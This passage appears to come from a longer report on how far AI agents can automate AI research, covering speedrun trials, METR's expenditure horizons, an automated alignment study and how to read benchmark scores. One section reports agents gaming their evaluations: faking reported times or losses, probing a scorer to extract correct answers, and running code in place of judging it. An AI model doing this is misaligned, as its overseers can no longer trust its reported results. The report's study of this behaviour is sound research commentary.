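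## What AI agents achieve when they run small experiments themselves

People took nearly all the steps in the speedrun's public history, so it shows how much small steps can achieve but not whether agents can take them. To test this more directly, researchers give an agent a small research problem with a score and a computing budget, let it run its own experiments, and compare its results with people's.

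### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The average rose steadily between those two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

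A 52-fold gain is nearly three fourfold gains in a row. But the human comparison stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show what a person would reach in a week. Anthropic also warns that the size of the gain depends on how bad the starting code is. Removing the waiting makes a program ten times as fast if its processor was idle 90% of the time, but only about 5% faster if it was idle 5% of the time. Frontier training code is much closer to the second case. The test also runs on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

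The comparison between models is more reliable because they all face the same task. It shows that agents have become much better at rewriting code when the goal is fixed and the result can be timed quickly. Mythos Preview beat top human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite, but Anthropic concludes in the system card that the model can't yet substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. METR (2026) cites a survey from the same card in which four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

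### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent work on the program he uses to train small language models. He called the set-up autoresearch. The agent repeats five steps:

1. It reads its instructions and the log of earlier experiments, then changes the training script.
2. It trains the model for about five minutes on one GPU.
3. A program that the agent can't edit measures how well the model predicts unseen text.
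4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. It logs the result and starts again without asking anyone.

The score, in bits per byte, measures prediction error against the raw text, so an agent can't improve it just by splitting the text into different tokens.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

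No one formally compared the agents with humans, but Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand and missed these changes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that the changes included adjusted optimizer constants and even new random seeds. A new seed can improve a score by luck, so some of the 20 changes may have had no effect. The gain on the larger model is better evidence of real improvement, since luck on one model should not carry over to another. Karpathy considered the adjustments real but not groundbreaking research, and found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

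About 97% of the experiments failed, which was practical only because each one was so small. Seven hundred five-minute runs take about 58 GPU-hours, a fifth of what Hugging Face used for one standard SmolLM3 trial. Seven hundred such trials would have taken about 203,000 GPU-hours, nearly three-quarters as much as the model's main training run. A company can't search this way unless an experiment that takes very little compute predicts what the company wants to know.

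### METR's expenditure horizon

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already spent two years improving the program. METR used it to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

METR first estimated what people's progress costs. It interviewed two contributors about six of their records, which had taken them about 140 hours and brought a combined gain of 9.8%. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from the code, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

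Six models then started from record 78, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had five days and up to $10,000, including the cost of its experiments, and could use 32 GPUs at once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR repeated their runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At the wage METR used, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a person's time, whereas all the human work on the speedrun comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made a minimal difference to the contest's progress.

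The horizon depends heavily on the estimated price of human progress:

| Assumed cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, because its figure leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and much of the time they spent thinking. One contributor estimated that this background thinking and discussion took about 500 hours over a year. If human progress took more effort than METR estimated, the agents did better relative to humans than the headline figure suggests.

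The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took. The rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of a few settings.

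Agents sometimes notice things that people have missed. By April 2026, four official speedrun records credited an agent alongside a person. METR found that in one of them, an agent called Station had discovered that the compiled program was silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had overlooked for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before these four records, or how much the people steered the agents.

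### Prime Intellect's speedrun agents

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models of the time, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for AI training, tested them on a different track of the speedrun. Contestants on that track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they are scored on how few training steps a model needs to reach the target loss, however long each step takes.

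In its earlier trial in May 2026, Prime Intellect ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for about two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But the agents could read other contestants' submissions, and Opus found one method central to its result in a public submission, only after a restart. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

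In August Prime Intellect cut off internet access and ran 18 models, each on eight GPUs. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result had by then fallen to 2,600. These are some of the best runs:

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
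| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could be due to chance. Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 steps is much less likely to be. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the table shows how each model performs on a good run.

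GPT-5.5 got down to about 2,950 steps in May, when it had access to other people's ideas, but only to 3,234 in August, when it didn't. It also had far less time in August, so the gap doesn't reflect only the effect of those ideas. Still, together with the failed search for new ideas, the gap suggests that people supplied a good deal of what the agents achieved in May.

Almost every model in the August trial found the same winning ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. A model's final loss varies with its random seed, so a useful change can look useless in a single run. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one run, or took their own bugs as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas once the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together.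 Knowing which results to trust is part of research taste, so these runs are some evidence that taste is improving along with coding skill, at least where feedback is quick. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and could not tell whether this was due to the contest or the models.

### The automated alignment study

The best result by agents on a more open problem comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves.

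The measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (score with the method − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it could train on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

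Those fractions come from the study, but the accuracies are invented. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and recovered 0.97. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. They cost about $18,000, including computing. At METR's wage of $150 an hour and eight hours a day, the two researchers' time would have cost about $16,800, so the budgets were similar. The tasks were less comparable, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

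People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. A fixed workflow did more harm than good. It prevented the agents from running small tests of an idea before committing to full training, as they did when left to themselves.

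Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. The study supports this for problems with one clear score and short experiments. Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and each training run took less than two hours.

### Greenblatt's trial and OpenAI's November figures

Greenblatt's AI research task, like METR's, began from something that people had already optimized well. In the Redwood Research post, he estimates that the agent made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small tweaks, was poor at choosing which ideas to pursue, and wasted time waiting for runs to finish. He thinks better prompting would fix some of the waste. The estimate is his own and he did not disclose the task, but his description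 closely matches what METR's reviewer saw.

In November 2026 OpenAI published new measurements of how agents affect its research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

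This casts doubt on the assumption that coding is the easy part for agents. Inference code must be correct and very fast, often across many machines, and Greenblatt had named that kind of software as hard to build by small improvements. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and may well delegate harder ones as agents improve. The 46% success rate therefore covers only delegated work, which may differ from the rest of their work.

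### The apple-picking model

Agents in these trials often gain quickly and then slow down. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both at METR, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. Agents can reach only the lower ones, a fraction λ of the total, but pick them more cheaply. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. Then

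apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The term beginning with λ represents the easier tasks, which both people and agents can do. The rest represents harder tasks, which spending on agents does not reduce.

Take an invented case in which agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast for the same money (λ = 0.5, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 for each $1,000):

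| Money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

The two are level at about $6,900, which is the agents' expenditure horizon. After the first run almost nothing is left within the agents' reach, so a company can't run them twice and get $13,800 worth of human work. In this example the company should spend only about $2,200 on agents before switching to people. By then the agents have picked 44% of the apples, which would have cost about $5,900 with people alone.

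Cunningham and Shetty conclude from the apple-picking model that each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, after which progress returns to the speed that people can sustain. A more capable generation can then make harder improvements, which brings another jump. Many forecasts instead assume that AI permanently multiplies researchers' output. Progress feeds on itself only if each generation's improvements are large enough to make the next generation's even larger, and that depends on how many easy improvements are left.

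METR's agents mostly followed the expected curve, but the newer ones were still improving after spending thousands of dollars. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its returns had clearly diminished, but it hadn't reached a limit. The model behind the expected curve also leaves out the help that agents give people, and it assumes that people's discoveries create no new easy improvements. Muon and its two later fixes in the speedrun contradict that assumption. Agents may therefore be more useful working with people who keep having ideas than working alone.

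Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated the value of agents on a well-optimized problem in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. METR later measured a lower value, 22 hours, perhaps because record 78 already included some improvements that agents had found.

### Luck, cheating and uncounted computing

An agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by chance. If 100 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about five will pass. METR's GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 runs seemed to make steady progress until METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. A trial without such repeats will usually overstate what its agents achieved.

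Agents may also remember the answers. METR first tried starting them from record 12, set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR excluded those runs. Starting from record 78 avoided the problem, because none of the models had knowledge of later records.

Some agents cheat. In early versions of METR's task, they tried to report false times or losses, so METR moved the timing and scoring into files the agents could not edit. Even then, some solutions froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, a trick the maintainer rejected as too closely fitted to the contest.

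The alignment study had worse cases. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some changed a single answer and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer for that example. On coding problems, the strong model was meant to learn to judge whether a program worked, but one agent ran the program instead. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched them, agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

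The cost of computing is easier to overlook. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of what most of METR's agents spent, partly because METR gave them more GPUs than they needed. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". Fable 5's best run used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours, not counting its abandoned runs. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents. An agent that saves a researcher a week of work may still not be worth using if it takes GPUs away from better experiments.

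### When a small gain survives at large scale

An improvement found on a tiny model is useful to a frontier company only if it also works on a big one. The alignment study did the most to test whether its methods worked in other settings. The agents had developed them on chat data, and the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

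Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 0.78, so Anthropic apparently did not test the method behind the 0.97. The method needs the large model to show clear preferences between pairs of answers before any training, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model too crudely. Such gains might still carry over in other cases, but this attempt shows that a method can score well on a small model and bring no clear gain on a large one.

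A change is more likely to help in other training runs if it doesn't depend on the details of one model. A faster way of loading data doesn't alter the model's calculations, so it should help any run that spends time waiting for data. A learning rate tuned for one model may be wrong for another, and the speedrun's maintainer expected most of the agents' adjustments to be of little use elsewhere. Karpathy's 20 changes did work on a model with twice as many layers, but that model was still far smaller than a frontier model.

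Small tests can also reject good ideas. In the alignment study, methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed because the small models were too weak to benefit, but they might work on stronger models. An agent that keeps only what helps a small model would discard these methods.

An agent doesn't have to predict whether a change will work at full size if it can test the change on the system that will use it. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best versions, made an important piece of code for training Gemini 23% faster. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well for the same reason at improving prompts and scaffolds, where a trial on the real model costs little. They expect much less from agents in pretraining, where only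 long, expensive runs show whether a change works at full size.

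## Whether coding benchmark scores predict research ability

The argument's last step is that coding skill carries over to much of AI research. The trials on small experiments only partly support this, because in nearly all of them the agent had a score to improve, and researchers often don't have one. Whether a high coding score predicts ability in the rest of research depends on why the two would be correlated.

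### Three reasons for transfer

Research may include some of the same tasks as coding benchmarks. For example, repairing the program that feeds data to a training run is much like repairing any other software. If the tasks do overlap, a coding score predicts only how well an agent will do on the part of research that resembles the benchmark. To support this, someone would have to draw tasks at random from a research team's work, count how many resemble the benchmark's, and show that agents succeed about as often on those as on the benchmark.

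Research may also require coding skill, since an agent with a good idea still has to write the experiment correctly. Suppose a project succeeds only if the code is correct and the agent has chosen well what to test, and the agent chooses well 10% of the time. Raising the chance of correct code from 30% to 90% triples the success rate, from 3% to 9%, but raising it from 90% to 100% adds only one percentage point. Coding scores could therefore predict research success well at first and poorly once the code is almost always correct. Evidence on why projects fail would help test this. If projects fail even when the code works, better coding won't help much.

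Coding and research skill may both reflect one general ability, so that whatever makes a model better at code also makes it a better judge of experiments. Only this explanation of the link would let a coding score predict research taste, but it is the hardest to test, because newer models are better at nearly everything and two skills can improve together just because developers trained for both. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model further on code alone and check whether it improves at research tasks that need no code, such as finding the flaw in a proposed experiment.

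Some evidence counts against a single general ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies had focused their training and a program can check the answers. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, and recent reinforcement learning had not focused on its set-up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a speed-up.

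### SWE-bench and code that works but needs more work

On SWE-bench, where an agent has to repair a reported fault so that the project's tests pass, models' scores rose from low single digits to close to 100% in two years, according to Anthropic. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a test accepts only the original repair, a model can pass by remembering that repair but fail by working out a different correct one. Some of the last few points on the benchmark may therefore measure memory.

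Code that passes the tests may also need more work before people can use it. METR studied this with 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and judged that a maintainer could accept none of them without substantial extra work. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job.

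The changes that passed the tests had most of the same other faults as those that failed:

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four changes is a very small sample. If half of all changes that passed the tests were acceptable, four in a row would still fall short about 6% of the time. A later comparison found roughly that rate. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench changes that had passed the tests, because they had poor code quality or broke the project's conventions.

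The results on the 18 tasks partly support trusting benchmarks. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour, and its 38% success rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours is close to what that estimate predicts. The benchmark score carried over to unfamiliar projects, as it should if the tasks are of the same kind, but it predicted only whether the code passed tests.

It is less clear how much this matters for research. METR points out that both projects are large and mature and have very high standards. A script for a single ablation needs little documentation and may never be read again. Agents have also improved. In late 2025 many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', but by mid-2026 they thought it was about as good. The table's first row is more worrying for a researcher, because one of the four changes that passed every test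 still had its main function wrong or incomplete, and a new experiment has no earlier result to compare the output with.

### Benchmarks closer to research

Reproducing a published result is one step closer to research. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a paper, reruns everything and checks whether it gets the same results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Anthropic is right to call this skill a prerequisite for original research, but in these tasks other people had already chosen the question, collected the data and written the analysis.

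MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, leaves more decisions to the agent. It consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. The agent decides what kind of model to train and how, and its score is the share of contests in which it would have won a medal against the human entrants. The best agent at release scored 16.9%, and by early 2026 the best agents scored more than 50%. The contests are old, so a model's training data may have included winning solutions.

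PostTrainBench, from early 2026, comes closest to what AI companies do. An agent gets a small pretrained model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The best agent in the first results averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The comparison is uneven, because the developers had far more time and computing power, while the agent could train for one test instead of for general use. Companies report using AI for something similar in their actual work. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

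The older RE-Bench results show how much a comparison between agents and human experts can depend on the time allowed. In 2024, with two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, and newer ones keep improving their results for days, as Claude Fable 5 did on the speedrun.

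In all four benchmarks, the goal is fixed and a program computes the score. Rising scores show that agents can do more of the work involved in research and that faulty code stops them less often, but not whether an agent would have picked a good goal.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no metric to improve. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. For each paper, they gave an agent the central research question and told it to produce a paper worth publishing. The original authors, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for GPUs.

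The agents did all the engineering without human help, and both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' main weakness was judging when they had answered the question, not coming up with ideas. They proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

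The agents also had warnings from AI reviewers, which read their drafts through dozens of rounds of revision and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. None of the agents' self-reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. So the models were apparently better at recognising weak research than at fixing it, which may be easier to correct through training than a complete lack of research taste.

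This is the clearest case where research still requires coding ability but is no longer limited by it. A model with a higher SWE-bench score might have written tidier code, but its papers would have been just as unconvincing.

Two papers are a small sample, though. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the failures, such as misjudging the time left and ignoring a page limit, look like ones a better scaffold could fix. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the scaffold is probably not the whole explanation. They had not yet tried Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.

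Conference acceptance is a weaker test, although it sounds more objective. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. If a weak paper has a 15% chance of getting in, submitting ten gives an 80% chance of at least one acceptance.

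Tests on ordinary professional work support the same conclusion as the two rejected papers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

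### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's test of research detours measures judgment on a much smaller scale. Claude Mythos Preview's next step was better than the researcher's at 64% of 129 moments, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and it says the comparison is not like-for-like.

Such a selection can have a very large effect. Suppose a model and a researcher each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other. At the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model still chooses well 80% of the time, so it looks far better than the researcher even though they are equally good.

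The models won only about 20% of the time in a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, which allows a rough correction to the 64% win rate at moments when the researcher had gone wrong. If researchers go wrong at one moment in ten, a model's overall win rate is 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%. It would reach 50% only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of moments. This estimate is crude, because both sets contain selected cases and the judge was a Claude model, but it suggests that the researchers were still choosing better than the models in spring 2026.

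The change over time is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. A rise from 51% to 64% between two models released months apart is a bit more than chance would usually produce with that many cases. This supports the view that judgment improves along with coding, at least for decisions whose result becomes clear within the same session.

### METR's November 2026 update

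METR's latest measurements cover judgment alongside checkable work. METR needed new measurements partly because its old tasks were too short. It had found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what those tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports the update, which uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

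Models continue to improve on checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

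Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good test of research taste because a useful evaluation has to measure something important that existing ones miss, and the scorers design evaluations themselves. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

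According to the same account, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This rating is hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody found the models' designs useful, and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Either way, the newer models have improved but have not yet produced an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

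OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks that its own employees assign them than on METR's original suite, as Newsroom America reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that benchmark-derived time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index. A separate comparison with the best models of early September implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

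An 80% horizon of twelve minutes seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours. Both can be true if success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, but a sixteenth of it when β is 0.5, and a sixteenth of three hours is about 11 minutes. So on real work, agents probably fail a fair number of short tasks too, for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request, missing context, or an impossible task. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach the 80% threshold.

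At 50% success the gap is smaller, but a working week is still 10 to 20 times as long as two to four hours, though some of the delegated tasks may have gone to weaker models than GPT-6 Astra. Greenblatt had guessed that horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

### Gains that pass-or-fail grading hides

People who expect models' judgment to improve soon can reasonably reply that a verdict such as "not useful" or "reject" doesn't distinguish a paper that almost succeeded from a hopeless one. Models could therefore get steadily better for years while every verdict stayed the same.

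One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, a small network, the judge, learns to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two programs then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each searches ahead for its best move. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

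Almost no attempt got the whole experiment right until GPT-5, when most did. But the models had been meeting more of the experiment's requirements since GPT-3.5. Their failures also became more subtle. GPT-3's code made little sense, and GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders where the hard parts belonged. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote versions that looked mostly correct but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying program cooperate with the honest one.

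Arithmetic alone produces much of this effect. If an attempt has the same independent chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, the chance of meeting all of them stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
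| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

The researcher also concludes that some tasks may look uncheckable now only because models are still so far from doing them well. Early attempts at this job were so bad that a checker could barely have told them apart, so in 2023 it would have looked unsuited to reinforcement learning. Once models wrote partly working versions, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

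This is a good argument against reading "no design was useful" as "no progress", and METR's change of rating for evaluation design fits it. It is weaker evidence that models are developing research taste. The debate experiment had already been published, so the list of requirements could be written from a known correct version. The experiment may well have been in the newer models' training data, and most of the work was code. Nobody can write 14 such requirements for choosing a good research question, at least not before the research is done. The table also counts against the optimists, because a project that needs many things to be right at once can stay out of reach long after a model has become good at each of them.

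### How to read a new benchmark score

Someone who meets a new score, and wants to know what it implies for research, can go through it in this order:

1. Find out what the agent received at the start. If it had a fixed goal and could see its score while it worked, the result applies to engineering tasks and well-specified experiments. MLE-bench and the speedrun are of this kind, and the papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned are not.

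2. Look at who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded. If a program did, look for a sample that people also reviewed, as METR did with its 15 code changes. The rate at which people would use the work is usually lower than the rate at which it passes.

3. Rule out memory and cheating. Older problems may be in the training data, and an agent with web access can find answers online. METR had to exclude several runs from its 18 tasks because the agent had found the human's own repair on GitHub.

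4. Compare the budgets. RE-Bench reversed its ranking between two hours and eight, so a claim that agents beat people needs a time limit, a cost, and the number of runs from which the developer picked the best.

5. Allow for the error in the measure. For time horizons, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% however the calculation changed, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is thus more reliable than any one figure. Equal multiples are not equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

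6. See where the score sits in its range. Near 100%, differences between models mean little. Near zero, look for partial credit before concluding that nothing has changed. It helps if the evaluator graded the stages of the work separately. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) proposes doing so with three scores: whether the directions an agent pursues lead quickly to a strong solution, whether it turns them into valid results, and how it uses feedback to decide what comes next.

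7. Decide which reason for transfer the claim needs. "Agents will write our training code" needs only shared tasks, and a good coding score supports it directly. "Agents will test ideas faster" treats coding as an input, and is believable where bad or slow code is what holds the team up. "Agents will choose the research programme" needs judgment to rise with coding skill, so look for the same model's results on tasks that people had to grade. For GPT-6 Astra's working week, the first of these claims has strong support. The last has very little so far, and a single evaluation design that METR's researchers wanted to use would be better evidence for it than another doubling of the time horizon.

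## How faster engineering changes the pace of research

An agent with poor judgment could still speed up research a good deal by taking over the engineering. How much it helps depends on what people do with the hours they save and on whether they have enough computing power for more experiments.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate. If engineering takes a share p of the working hours and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

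1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

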